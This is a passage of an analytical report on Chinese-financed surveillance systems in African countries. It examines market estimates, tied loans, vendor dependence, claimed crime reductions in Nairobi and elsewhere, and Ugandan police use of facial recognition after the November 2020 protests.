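### Could the African market be worth $10 billion?

Roberts told *Jeune Afrique* that the market across the continent "could reach $10 billion". ADF Magazine doesn't report how he arrived at that number, but scaling up the study's total gives a similar figure. The study covers about a fifth of Africa's countries, and five times $1.926 billion is about $9.6 billion.

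That method works only if the other 44 countries resemble the 11, and they probably don't. All 11 were already buyers, and they include Nigeria, the most populous country in Africa. Many of the other countries are small or very poor, and some may have bought nothing. The nine countries with known costs spent an average of $214 million each. At that average, 47 of the continent's 55 governments would have to be buyers for the total to reach $10 billion.

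The known buyers are far fewer. Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* counts 16 African governments that use Huawei surveillance technology, although Huawei is only one of several suppliers. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, from the American policy institute CSIS, names five users of Chinese smart-city surveillance outside the 11: Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Morocco and South Africa. ADF Magazine adds the Republic of the Congo, where cameras have spread through the two main cities, and Guinea, which signed a $56 million agreement the day after the study came out.

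Adding these countries to the table gives a rough estimate of total spending. The 2023 study put Ghana and Morocco at more than $250 million each. That $500 million and Guinea's contract bring the total to about $2.5 billion. If Algeria, Rwanda, Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and the Republic of the Congo each spent the average of $214 million, the total rises to about $3.8 billion. To reach $10 billion, the other 37 countries would need to have spent an average of $168 million each, which seems unlikely. Secret purchases could push the total well above $3.8 billion, but $10 billion is probably at least twice what governments have already spent on camera networks.

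Roberts may have been including future sales, since he said "could reach", or more than cameras, since he spoke of "surveillance-related contracts". On the broader definition, $10 billion would be low, because at the rate the network estimated in 2023, the five countries in that study alone would spend more than that within a decade.

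## Who sells and finances the systems?

Chinese companies sell most of the systems, and Chinese state banks lend governments most of the money to pay for them. Many of the loans require governments to buy Chinese products, so it is hard to tell whether another supplier would have charged less.

### How a typical deal works

The researchers illustrate the arrangement with a loan of $250 million from the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), according to Semafor. The amount is an example and doesn't refer to a particular country. A deal of this kind has roughly five steps:

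1. A vendor such as Huawei or ZTE offers a ministry a safe-city package, with the prospect of Chinese finance.
2. The ministry signs a contract with the vendor that sets the price and lists the equipment.
3. China Eximbank lends the government $250 million as a soft loan, tied to Chinese goods and services.
4. The government gets cameras from Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer, and Huawei or ZTE builds the command centre.
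5. Huawei or ZTE trains the operators and services the centre, while the government repays the bank over many years.

Most of the borrowed money therefore goes to Chinese companies, and the debt stays with the African government.

A surveillance package can include more than cameras. In Burkina Faso, which is not one of the 11 countries, China Eximbank lent 560 million yuan for a project that combines 900 surveillance cameras with about 800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 560 million government concessional loan*. Huawei is one of the two contractors. A company that has already built a country's data network is well placed to sell it cameras. Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports that Huawei and ZTE have built around 70% of Africa's 4G mobile infrastructure.

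### What a soft loan is worth

Polity's *China is helping build Africa's cities* (2026), which covers Chinese-funded projects in six cities, describes some Chinese loans at very low interest rates and others at almost 7%, with up to two decades to repay. Digital projects often get better terms.

A government that repays the $250 million in 20 equal yearly payments would pay about $15.3 million a year at 2% interest and $23.6 million at 7%. If it would otherwise borrow at 7%, its payments on the 2% loan are worth $162 million today, and the other $88 million is in effect a gift. The loan would then be 35% concessional on AidData's scale of loan generosity, which runs from 0% to 100%.

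The vendor can cancel out the benefit of the low interest rate by charging too much. If another company would sell the same system for $162 million, the government could borrow that sum at 7%, buy from it and make the same yearly payments. A Chinese price 54% above the competitor's would therefore use up the whole benefit. An open tender could reveal such a difference, but a tied loan shuts out bidders from other countries.

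Some Zambian officials suspected Huawei of overcharging for Smart Zambia, a related project for data centres, broadband and online government services that the company built with a soft loan from China Eximbank. In interviews for *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* (Li, 2026), they cited an email system that cost nearly $2.5 million for 12,000 users, or about $208 each. A finance ministry official thought the state telephone company could have done the work for much less. The procurement authority became involved only after the government had signed the contract, and approved it retroactively. The claims of overcharging are officials' opinions and not audit findings, but the case shows how a tied loan can weaken the checks that would normally catch a high price.

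### Are the lenders private banks?

Rest of World and ADF Magazine both report that, according to the study, "private Chinese banks" provide the money. The Chinese state owns every Chinese lender in the documented deals, so "private" is wrong. Wakabi himself referred to "Chinese state-linked banks" in his interview with CIVICUS.

The two main lenders, China Eximbank and China Development Bank, are policy banks, which a state uses to carry out its economic policy. CMI, a Norwegian development research institute, says they encourage Chinese companies to go abroad and get foreign governments to buy Chinese goods and services. The two banks provide nearly 94% of project lending in the six cities that Polity covers.

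Commercial banks also lend for surveillance. China Construction Bank, a state-owned commercial bank, lent Equatorial Guinea $70.3 million for a video surveillance project at a variable interest rate that began at about 4.9%, according to AidData's *China Construction Bank provides $70.3 million loan for Video Surveillance Project*.

| Borrower | Lender | Type of lender | Loan | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
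| Nigeria | China Eximbank | State policy bank | $399.5 million | ZTE |
| Zambia | China Development Bank | State policy bank | $178.5 million | ZTE |
| Zambia | Citibank, UK branch | Private American bank | $78.6 million | ZTE |
| Equatorial Guinea | China Construction Bank | State commercial bank | $70.3 million | Huawei and a Chinese state company |
| Burkina Faso | China Eximbank | State policy bank | 560 million yuan | Huawei and another Chinese company |

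The ownership of the vendors is less uniform. AidData lists ZTE as state-owned and Huawei as private, while CSIS calls Huawei a state-owned enterprise.

State ownership of the banks matters most when a borrower has trouble repaying. Zambia defaulted on its debts in 2020, and its next government cancelled or tried to renegotiate several Chinese-financed projects. Li explains that this saved money but risked a quarrel with the Chinese lenders whose agreement Zambia needed to restructure its debts.

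### Zambia's loans and the dispute over ZTE

Zambia's camera project shows how uncertain the price of a single system can be. AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project* describes the project's history.

In January 2013, Zambia's Ministry of Home Affairs signed a $210 million contract with ZTE for cameras in Lusaka, the capital. That September the home affairs minister, Edgar Lungu, cancelled it after a public outcry and allegations of corruption, including possible kickbacks to ruling party officials. An anti-corruption network of African parliamentarians said ZTE had got the contract without going through the bidding process and that other bidders had offered lower prices. Lungu referred the case to the Anti-Corruption Commission and the Auditor General. AidData doesn't report what they concluded.

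Lungu became president in 2015, and that April a deputy minister announced that the government would revive the bid. ZTE got a new contract in 2016. That October, China Development Bank agreed to lend $178.5 million for it, and in 2017 the government borrowed another $78.6 million from Citibank's UK branch.

The network's 2023 study put Zambia's spending at more than $250 million, but its 2026 study put it at $210 million. The figures probably differ because the first is based on the two loans, which total $257.1 million, and the second on the price of the 2013 contract.

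The 2016 contract was probably also priced at $210 million. The Chinese loan is exactly 85% of that amount, the same share that China Eximbank lent for Nigeria's system. Zambia would have had to find the remaining $31.5 million elsewhere, and Citibank's loan would have exceeded that by $47.1 million. The extra money could have paid for insurance, fees or more equipment, or the price could have risen.

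The 2026 figure may instead come from AidData's conversion of the Chinese loan into 2021 prices, which gives $210.8 million. If so, the figure excludes the Citibank loan, and its match with the contract price is a coincidence.

All these figures are commitments, so they don't show what Zambia has spent. Construction began in December 2017, but a parliamentary committee found the project still in its initial stages in June 2019. The project was due to finish in November 2020, but by February 2022 AidData had found no evidence that it was complete. The 1,600 smart cameras that the 2026 study lists for Zambia could include some installed since then or some that exist only in a contract.

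It isn't clear that the ZTE loan was soft, either. It came from the China Development Bank, and AidData couldn't find its interest rate or repayment period. Outsiders often can't tell whether a Chinese loan is generous, because China doesn't report its lending terms to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the group of mostly rich countries that sets the rules for what counts as aid.

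### Suppliers from other countries

The researchers also count suppliers from South Korea, Russia, the United Arab Emirates, the United States, Israel, France, Spain, Iran and Japan. The best-documented sale is Honeywell's in Egypt. Published summaries of the study name the other countries without matching them to products, so the list doesn't show whether a country's companies supplied one piece of software or a national network.

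The summaries also differ on which countries supply the technology. Wakabi told CIVICUS that Israeli, South Korean and American firms sell surveillance technology in Africa but that Chinese companies are the main suppliers. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) attributes the non-Chinese parts mainly to Israeli firms. That may be accurate for surveillance in general, since the network's 2023 study found Israeli companies among the main exporters of phone-hacking software, but that finding is weaker evidence about street cameras.

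Even an incomplete list shows that governments can buy from suppliers outside China. But it is hard for a rival company to match the Chinese financing as well as the product.

### Why it is hard to change vendors

A government that buys a complete package depends on the vendor long after the cameras are installed. Wakabi lists maintenance, system management and upgrades as areas of dependence.

Much of a city's dependence on its vendor comes from the software. Each developer's face recognition program produces its own kind of template, which other companies' programs generally can't read. A city that changed programs would have to create new templates from the original photographs, and it would lose the use of any sightings stored only as templates. The new program would also have to work with the existing cameras, command centre and police databases. Staying with the first vendor is easier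 even if it raises its prices, which strengthens its position when the maintenance contract comes up for renewal.

If a government refused to pay, the cameras might keep recording, but the recognition software would fall further behind newer products every year, and broken equipment would not be repaired.

A government can become more dependent on its supplier as its surveillance network grows, because each phase gives it another reason to buy equipment that works with what it already has. Cameroon began with 70 Huawei cameras in six places in 2014, and its government reportedly hopes to have 24,000 across the country, according to the China Global South Project, a news organisation that covers China's relations with developing countries.

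Governments still have some power over their suppliers. In a digital television project with the Chinese company StarTimes, Zambia deported the Chinese head of the joint venture in 2019 and ended the visas of ten other Chinese employees. In 2023, Zambian officials went to Beijing to ask for debt relief, and StarTimes agreed to consider it. Li describes Zambia as highly dependent on Chinese technology, experts and standards, but a vendor with unpaid bills and unfinished work also needs the government's cooperation.

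### Who outside the country can see the data?

The vendor's engineers are the foreigners most likely to have access, because they may need to log in to a system to repair or update it. They may also be able to view or copy footage, depending on their permissions and on whether the government records what they do. Wakabi says that parliaments and the public rarely know how these systems store data or who can see it, so few people outside the police and the vendor could check whether engineers have viewed or copied footage.

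An engineer's access to the data doesn't show that the Chinese government receives it. The best-known allegation about Huawei's staff in Africa, which the company denied, is that they helped Ugandan officials spy on an opponent. If true, this was a Chinese company helping an African government, which is a different danger from Chinese espionage.

The most specific claim about data going to China comes from CSIS, which writes that Zimbabweans' biometric data goes there under a deal with CloudWalk, a Chinese face recognition company. CloudWalk would have a commercial reason to want the data, which could train its software to recognize African faces. The claim is plausible, but an agreement to send data is weaker evidence than a record of what the government sent.

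Hidden access is a third possibility. In DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), Bulelani Jili, who researches Chinese technology exports to Africa, warns of a "real risk" of backdoors, which are secret ways into hardware or software. To confirm one, specialists would have to inspect the equipment or detect it sending data it shouldn't. Jili's warning is a good reason to inspect equipment before buying it, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used a backdoor.

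Foreign access is technically possible, and there is a specific allegation of it in Zimbabwe. But the case that Beijing watches African streets through these cameras is much weaker than the case that African governments misuse them, which is the danger the 2026 study focuses on.

### Guinea's contract and the spread to other countries

The latest known agreement is Guinea's $56 million deal of 13 March 2026. A China Eximbank loan will pay for surveillance at 324 sites in eight cities, according to *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa* (Shinn, 2026). The average cost is about $173,000 per site.

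Imedias' *Guinea Safe City* reports an earlier framework agreement, worth €50 million, under which China would provide the finance and Huawei would build the system. The plan included cameras with facial recognition and software that analyses behaviour, a command centre that alerts the police in real time, and traffic control in Conakry, the capital. The planning minister, Ismaël Nabé, argued that Guinea couldn't prosper without security for its citizens and for investments. The March agreement probably put this plan into effect, since the two prices would be equal at an exchange rate of $1.12 to the euro.

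At least 26 African countries have Chinese safe-city systems that are operating, planned or stalled. Shinn, a former American ambassador to Ethiopia, takes that number from the China-Africa Security Radar, a publication that follows China's security ties with the continent. CSIS describes nine countries as current users, and Jili counts 16 governments as customers for Huawei's surveillance technology. The three counts measure different things. The figure of 26 is the best guide to how many governments have tried to buy a system, but it overstates how many have one that works.

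### Chinese strategy or African demand?

Researchers disagree about how much China is pushing this technology on African governments and how much those governments are seeking it out. The trade depends on decisions in Beijing if China's strategy is the main cause, whereas governments driven mainly by local demand would look for other suppliers if China stopped selling.

There is good evidence of a Chinese strategy. In 2015 China began to promote the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of its Belt and Road programme of infrastructure abroad, and Nyabiage describes safe-city projects as part of it. The tied loans also support this strategy. Zambia's project was revived when China Development Bank agreed to finance it, three years after the Zambian government cancelled the first contract.

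The Digital Silk Road may have sped up sales of these systems, but the trade began before the programme did. Nigeria signed with ZTE in 2010 and Zambia did so in 2013, and Cameroon installed its first Huawei cameras in 2014.

African leaders also have their own reasons to buy. President Lungu wanted Smart Zambia as an achievement to show voters before the 2016 election, according to several of Li's interviewees, and some alleged that senior ministers stood to gain from commissions. Officials doubted the price, but one told Li that little could be done because "this is a project the President wanted to pursue". After Lungu lost power in 2021, the Chinese lenders and vendors remained the same, but officials judged his plans to expand surveillance in Lusaka politically risky and financially questionable.

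Jili thinks both sides drive the trade. China has diplomatic and technological ambitions, and African leaders want affordable equipment that promises to fill gaps in infrastructure and deal with crime. He also warns that treating these purchases as entirely free choices would "romanticize African volition" by ignoring the limits on what African governments can do. For example, a minister may want cameras but have only one lender willing to finance them.

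Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, is more sceptical of accounts that put China at the centre. He accepts that governments have abused Chinese-supplied systems, but argues that other concerns about Huawei's and ZTE's projects rest on ambiguities and assumptions that need testing, such as the assumption that a Chinese system brings Chinese political methods with it.

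Beijing presents the technology as a means to "stability, security and development", according to Marina Rudyak, a specialist in Chinese foreign policy at Heidelberg University, whom ADF Magazine quotes from *Jeune Afrique*. She adds that this fits a model in which stability depends on control of public space and the absence of dissent, and that Chinese propaganda discourages debate about it. Huawei denied the allegation about its staff in Uganda, and ZTE answered criticism in Nigeria by saying it had delivered what the contract required. In their known replies, neither vendor addressed whether a company should sell such a system to a government that has no law to control its use.

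Local demand probably decides whether a government buys a surveillance system, while Chinese finance has more influence on the system's size and supplier. Malawi turned down a Chinese package, which would be hard to explain if Chinese pressure were decisive, and Egypt gave its largest documented contract to an American company. If Chinese banks stopped lending, poorer governments would probably build smaller networks or build them later, but a government with its own money could still buy from another supplier.

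## Do the systems reduce crime or terrorism?

Cameras probably reduce street theft somewhat when police watch the screens, but there is no good evidence either way on terrorism. Nobody appears to have tested the effect properly in any of the 11 countries, so the best evidence comes from elsewhere, especially Latin America.

### Why governments say they need the cameras

Wakabi told CIVICUS that governments present the systems as tools for crime prevention, counter-terrorism, modernisation and urban management. Their case is strongest for a fast-growing city with too few police and a real threat of attack, such as Nairobi.

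In 2013 al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, attacked Nairobi's Westgate shopping mall and killed 69 people in a three-day siege. According to Nairobi News' *Nairobi streets safer as crime rate drops*, the Kenyan government installed 1,800 cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa partly in response to al-Shabaab's attacks. It also wanted to reduce the armed crime that had earned the capital the name "Nairobbery". In Uganda, President Yoweri Museveni ordered cameras for the main towns and highways after gunmen murdered the police spokesman, Andrew Felix Kaweesi, in March 2017.

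Cameras also let a small force watch more streets. At the end of 2025, Kenya had one police officer for every 525 civilians, according to the news site Nairobi Leo. The police want one for every 450.

Emergency response is another reason. *Huawei's surveillance tech in Kenya* (Francois, 2020) says that before the new system, Nairobi police dealt with calls in the order they arrived and could take hours to respond. Huawei's description of the project, titled *Safaricom* after its Kenyan partner, adds that the old police radios carried only voice and short messages. Operators can now see where patrols are and send the nearest one.

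Faster dispatch is valuable even if crime doesn't fall, but it requires radios and satellite positioning, not facial recognition. A government can add facial recognition to the same platform later. In Engineering News' *Safe city systems to support smart city development in Africa*, Edwin Diender, a Huawei vice-president, said that an integrated platform makes it easier to add functions and agencies. Emergency response can therefore justify buying the platform without justifying every later police use of it.

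### What the researchers looked for

The researchers searched court records and found few prosecutions secured with footage and no "attributable reduction in terrorism or serious crime", as Ozibo quotes the study. Published summaries don't say how many cases, which courts or which years the search covered.

Court records could miss some of the ways cameras help. If footage leads police to a robber who then confesses, the judgment may mention only the confession. Dean Yu, the head of Huawei Kenya, said in IT-Online's *Counting the economic benefit of safe cities* (2016) that recorded evidence was raising conviction rates, but he gave no figures. Courts and police must also be able to use the technology. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system* (2026) describes the use of AI there as still limited in July 2026, so there are probably few prosecutions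 based on face matches in Zambia.

It is defensible to say there is "no compelling evidence" of a benefit, but that doesn't show the systems have none. When CIVICUS asked whether they were achieving their purpose, Wakabi replied, "No, there is no compelling evidence that they have". His opening "no" claims more than the rest of the sentence supports. Showing that cameras don't work would take a study precise enough to detect a worthwhile reduction in crime, and no such study exists for these countries. Nigeria's federal network can't settle the question because it hardly ever ran.

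### What a valid test needs

To estimate the effect of cameras, researchers need to compare the change in crime after installation with the change in similar areas without cameras, because crime rises and falls for many other reasons. If crime falls by 30% in streets with cameras and by 25% in similar streets without them, researchers can attribute only about five percentage points of the fall to the cameras.

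Crime data can also mislead. Many victims never go to the police, and cameras may encourage more of them to do so, which could raise recorded crime even if actual crime fell. Police who want to justify an expensive purchase may have an incentive to record fewer crimes. Researchers can check police figures against emergency calls or surveys of victims.

Finally, thieves may move to streets without cameras. A study of only the watched streets would count the moved crimes as prevented. If researchers use the streets where the thieves went as their comparison, the error is even larger.

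### Huawei's claim for Nairobi

Huawei said crime fell by 46% from 2014 to 2015 in the areas of Nairobi and Mombasa that its system covered. ITWeb Africa's *ICT collaboration adds layer of safety to Nairobi, Mombasa* attributes the figure to the Kenyan police's annual report.

Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin checked the claim in *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (CSIS, 2019). Police statistics showed a smaller fall in crime than claimed in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, and by 2017 reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before installation. They called some of Huawei's claimed benefits "grossly exaggerated". When Bloomberg covered their work, Nairobi's police didn't answer its questions and the interior ministry declined to comment, according to BloombergQuint's *Huawei's Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*.

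The police figures support most of this criticism, but they are messy.

| Year | Crimes reported in Nairobi |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 8,929 |
| 2014 | 6,732 or 7,288 |
| 2015 | 4,383 |
| 2016 | 4,954 |
| 2017 | 7,434 |
| 2020 | 5,844 |
| 2023 | 11,108 |
| 2024 | 9,717 |

The figures for 2013 to 2016 come from police reports, the one for 2017 from Francois, and the later ones from Kipkemoi (2025), in *Nairobi led in crime as cases surged in 2024*. The police published two figures for 2014. The lower one is from that year's report, as cited in The Standard's *The 2014 national crime statistics*, and the higher one is from the National Police Service's *Crime Situation Report 2015* (2024). The fall in 2015 was therefore 35% or 40%, depending on which 2014 figure is used.

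Reported crimes in Mombasa rose by 8%, from 2,946 to 3,194. Reported crimes in the two cities together fell by 22% or 26%, about half the drop Huawei claimed.

This doesn't quite refute Huawei's claim, which was about the areas the cameras covered and not whole cities. But even if true, the claim is weak evidence that the cameras worked. Suppose half of Nairobi's crime had been in the covered areas. If crime fell by 46% there and by 40% across the city, it must have fallen by 34% in the rest of Nairobi, without cameras. Crime in the covered areas would then have been only about 18% lower than if it had followed the rest of the city, and the cameras' effect would be smaller still if something else also reduced crime there.

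The 2015 fall in reported crime had other possible causes. Reported crime had already fallen by at least 18% in 2014, the year the cameras were installed. Police told Nairobi News that cameras explained the 2015 fall, but their own report for that year doesn't list cameras among the measures used to curb crime. It credits community policing, faster investigations and more patrols, and describes a crackdown on illegal alcohol that led to 17,233 arrests. Reported crime also swung sharply in Kenya's Eastern region, falling by 32% in 2014 and rising by 72% in 2015.

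Nairobi News also credited surveillance of buildings in Nairobi with a 36% drop in theft from them. In the police tables, the 36% drop is for the whole country and follows an 81% rise the year before.

CSIS's criticism that crime in 2017 was above its "pre-installation" level holds only if that level is taken from 2014, when the cameras were going up. Crime in 2017 was 17% lower than in 2013, the last full year without them. The 2023 record is also hard to interpret, because Nairobi's population grew by about 40% between the 2009 and 2019 censuses. The figures do show that the 2015 fall didn't last. In 2026 the government was setting up a metropolitan police unit to bring the city's crime down, according to The Standard's *Revealed*.

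Other claims about the systems are even harder to check. In a presentation that CSIS found, Huawei says its product raised "citizen satisfaction" from 60.2% to 98.3% in a place it calls "XX Safe City".

### Why terrorism is harder to test

Kenyan police recorded 47 terrorist incidents in 2014 and 30 in 2015, a fall of 36%. But the National Police Service's *Annual Crime Report 2016* (2024) puts the 2015 figure at 52, which would be a rise of 11%. Deaths rose from 173 to 205, mostly because of one attack on a university in Garissa.

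Neither count measures the effect of the cameras, which were in Nairobi and Mombasa. Garissa is hundreds of kilometres from both cities. The police wrote that terrorist activity in 2016 was limited to four counties in the north-east and on the coast, none of which includes either city.

Major attacks in Nairobi itself are too rare for statistics to help much. If they happened once every five years on average, about 37% of five-year periods would have none by chance. A period without attacks after installation is therefore weak evidence that the cameras prevented any.

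The best argument for the system is its use during an attack. In January 2019, al-Shabaab gunmen stormed an upmarket hotel in Nairobi. Francois reports that the command centre helped to direct the response and traced the attackers' vehicle, and that the siege ended in less than 24 hours. A police officer trained to use the system said it had saved many lives. He and a Huawei manager are the main witnesses, and neither is independent, but the siege was shorter than Westgate's, which is consistent with their accounts. The cameras didn't prevent the attack, though, and attackers who expect to die have little reason to fear being identified.

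### How much crime do cameras prevent elsewhere?

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), the largest review of the evidence, combined 76 studies that compared places with and without cameras. The table gives its main results as summarised in *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* by the College of Policing, the British police's professional body. "No clear change" means the combined result was not statistically significant, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

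| Setting or offence | Change in crime | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| All settings | −13% | 76 |
| Car parks | −37% | 8 |
| Residential areas | −12% | 16 |
| Town and city centres | no clear change | 33 |
| Drug offences | −20% | 6 |
| Vehicle crime | −14% | 23 |
| Property crime | −14% | 22 |
| Violent crime | no clear change | 29 |
| Disorder | no clear change | 6 |

Car parks are small and enclosed, with few entrances, so cameras can cover most of the space. City centres, where safe-city packages usually put their cameras, are much harder to cover. The lack of a clear effect on violence also weakens the case made by governments that justify the systems as a response to serious crime.

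Crime fell by 15% where someone actively monitored the screens, but did not fall significantly where nobody did. It fell by 34% where cameras were combined with several other measures, such as better lighting and fencing.

British and American studies make up 58 of the 76, and the review found larger effects in Britain than elsewhere. Many older studies were also weak. Alexandrie's *Surveillance cameras and crime* mentions an influential evaluation of 13 British projects. Police-recorded crime fell substantially in six of them, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

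Studies with better designs still find a benefit. Alexandrie reviewed seven studies in which camera locations varied randomly or almost randomly. Crime fell by 24% to 28% in public streets and urban underground stations, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*. That is more encouraging than the larger review's result for city centres, but it is based on far fewer studies.

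### Evidence from Latin America

Studies from Colombia, Ecuador and Uruguay are more relevant to the 11 African countries than British studies, because they cover places that are poorer and have more crime than most of Britain.

In Medellín, Colombia, the authorities chose 587 camera sites at the same time but had installed cameras at only 448 by April 2015. Because paperwork and logistics largely decided which sites came first, *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, 2020) could compare places that already had cameras with similar places still waiting. Reported crime fell by 19% within about 120 metres of a new camera, with property crime down 17% and violent crime down 26%.

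Arrests didn't rise. Each shift still had 12 operators, so each operator had to watch 69 cameras instead of 32. The researchers conclude that seeing the cameras deterred offenders, since the cameras weren't helping the police catch more of them.

Ecuador's system, which Chinese companies largely supplied, is closer to the African ones. *Police video surveillance and crime* (Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez, 2025) studied 4,730 police cameras using 447,000 reported property crimes and 2.2 million emergency calls. Crime fell by about 33% on the blocks with cameras but rose in places more than 300 metres away, which the researchers interpret as crime moving out of view. The net reduction was about 12%, concentrated in poor, crowded urban areas.

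This casts some doubt on the result from Medellín. Gómez and colleagues found no clear sign of displacement, but they looked for it only between 120 and 300 metres from a camera and used places farther away as their comparison. If thieves in Medellín also moved more than 300 metres, the researchers would have missed the displaced crime and overstated the benefit.

In Montevideo, Uruguay, crime fell 20% in the monitored areas. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Safe city* attributes the drop to the cameras and extra police together, so the cameras' share is unknown. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* reports no effect on assaults and domestic violence indoors.

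A working, monitored network in an African city might therefore reduce reported street crime by roughly 10% to 20%, but the number of crimes prevented would be modest. Ecuador's net reduction was about 5,800 reported crimes a year, or 1.2 per camera. Medellín's reduction per camera was about the same if the cameras' views didn't overlap. Kenya's system cost about $110,000 per camera, so at that rate each reported crime prevented over ten years would cost roughly $9,000, before running costs. This estimate is crude because it leaves out unreported crimes and includes the cost of command centres and networks that have other uses.

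None of these studies isolates the effect of facial recognition. Only a small share of Ecuador's cameras had it, and the Medellín study attributes the effect it found to the cameras' visibility. A thief can't tell by looking whether a camera recognises faces. Ordinary cameras may therefore provide most of the benefit, while much of the danger to political opponents comes from the software that identifies people.

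### Do Senegal and Zambia face a serious threat?

According to the announcement carried by IPS, Zambia and Senegal have no "terrorist threat or serious crime challenges", which is wrong for Senegal. In July 2025, fighters from JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, attacked army positions in several towns in western Mali, including Diboli, on the Senegalese border. Senegal has not had attacks on that scale at home, but its government has good reason to prepare for them. The country has also faced a separatist rebellion in its southern region of Casamance since 1982, though there is now much less fighting.

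Wakabi's phrase "relatively low terrorism threats" is accurate for Zambia, which has no insurgency, but in Senegal it describes the past better than the current risk. "Serious crime challenges" is too vague to test, and Lusaka has robberies and burglaries like other large cities.

Surveillance can't explain the low threat in Zambia, which was already peaceful when construction of its camera network began in December 2017. In Senegal, the danger is greatest near the Mali border, hundreds of kilometres from Dakar, so city cameras would do little to stop fighters from crossing. The cameras might help after an attack in the capital, as they apparently did in Nairobi.

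Wakabi also told CIVICUS that surveillance in the countries studied "far exceeds any actual or perceived security threat". That claim is too sweeping for Kenya, where terrorists killed 205 people in 2015, and for Nigeria and Mozambique, which have faced long jihadist insurgencies. In those countries, the stronger objection is that city cameras do little against armed groups that operate mainly in rural areas.

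### Does the benefit make mass surveillance necessary?

To pass the legal test of necessity, a government must show that the threat is real, that the cameras help to reduce it, and that something less intrusive wouldn't work about as well.

The Latin American results are good evidence that cameras have some use, and a government could reasonably cite them to defend monitored cameras in streets with many robberies. They do much less to justify a network that recognises every passer-by, because nobody has shown that recognition prevents more crime than a camera alone. A government could test this by turning on recognition in some districts and not others, and having independent researchers compare the results.

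Cities can also try to reduce crime without identifying residents or recording where they go, for example by installing street lights. Adam Lane, a Huawei public affairs director, told Francois that lighting, drug use, unemployment and inequality all affect security and that "our solution cannot address these".

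## How have Uganda and Kenya used surveillance against protesters and opponents?

Ugandan police have said they used cameras and facial recognition to find people after protests in November 2020. No similar statement from Kenya is known, and the evidence about abducted activists there points to phones and social media more than to street cameras. Both countries have a Huawei camera network and security forces accused of seizing government critics, but that alone doesn't show that the cameras led to the seizures.

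Police can trace a person in four main ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| Method | What the police learn | What would show they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Street cameras | A face or number plate at a place and time | Footage, a record of a match, police testimony |
| Phone data | Roughly where the phone is and whom it calls; with spyware, its messages too | The phone company's records, a court order, traces of spyware |
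| Social media | Opinions, photographs, contacts, sometimes a real name | Charges that quote the posts |
| Informers | Names, addresses and plans | Testimony, or a police statement |

Police often combine these methods. They may get a name from a post on X, a phone number from the SIM card register, and a location from the phone company, without using a camera.

### Kampala's Huawei cameras

Uganda put up its first street cameras in 2007 for a Commonwealth summit. They stood at junctions on the delegates' routes in Kampala and Entebbe, and critics questioned whether they worked, according to Unwanted Witness, a Ugandan digital rights group. President Museveni ordered the present network after the murders of 2017. Installation in Kampala began in July 2018, and by August 2019 the city had about 2,500 cameras, according to the news site Techpoint Africa.

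Huawei supplied this system for $126 million. The 2026 study's figures for Uganda are higher, at $189 million and 5,000 cameras. The difference may be due to a second phase, which began in towns outside the capital in January 2020.

The police run the network and watch live feeds at a national command centre in Naguru, a district of Kampala. Museveni said in 2020 that the network had 83 monitoring centres, 522 operators and 50 commanders, according to *Uganda is using Huawei's facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), a Quartz Africa article on Yahoo. If the operators worked in three equal shifts, each would have watched about 29 of the 5,000 cameras. That is a realistic number, which suggests that the system works, unlike Nigeria's federal network.

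Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* reports that the government has kept the details of the contract secret. The police also planned to connect the cameras to the tax, identity and immigration agencies, but may not have done so.

In 2019 Ingrid Turinawe, a leader of what was then Uganda's largest opposition party, called the police CCTV cameras "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us", as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). The police spokesman, Fred Enanga, denied that the force was using Huawei's technology to monitor opposition figures, according to Fierce Sensors' *Uganda confirms its use of Huawei facial recognition technology*.

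### The arrests after the November 2020 protests

On 18 November 2020, police arrested Robert Kyagulanyi, a singer and presidential candidate better known as Bobi Wine, while he was campaigning in eastern Uganda. Protests and riots followed for two days, and 54 people died, according to *Uganda 2020*, a human rights summary.

The police announced almost immediately that they would use footage to find suspects. That Sunday, Enanga said they had arrested 836 people and that detectives were using "widespread CCTV technology, both public and private, licence plate readers and facial recognition", according to New Vision's *Over 800 held as police intensifies hunt for rioters*. This is the best evidence from either country that police used smart cameras against people connected with a protest, because the police themselves said it and named the technology.

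The Quartz Africa article says the cameras helped with some of the 836 arrests, without saying how many. The Observer's *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020) attributes more than 1,000 arrests to Huawei's facial recognition but gives no source. Police probably caught many of these people on the spot or found them in other ways. Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020) reports that detained protesters were identifying their accomplices and hideouts, and that security agencies had deployed officers covertly to find the ringleaders. Informers therefore account for some of the arrests too.

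Enanga's statement also doesn't show that everyone the police found was a peaceful critic. The police said they were looking for people who had burned tyres in the road, looted shops and undressed women wearing yellow, the ruling party's colour. Any police force would search footage for evidence of such attacks. But Human Rights Watch (2023) documented arbitrary arrests and unlawful detention of alleged protesters in this period. According to Enanga, the police had charged only 362 of the 836, or 43%, by that Sunday.

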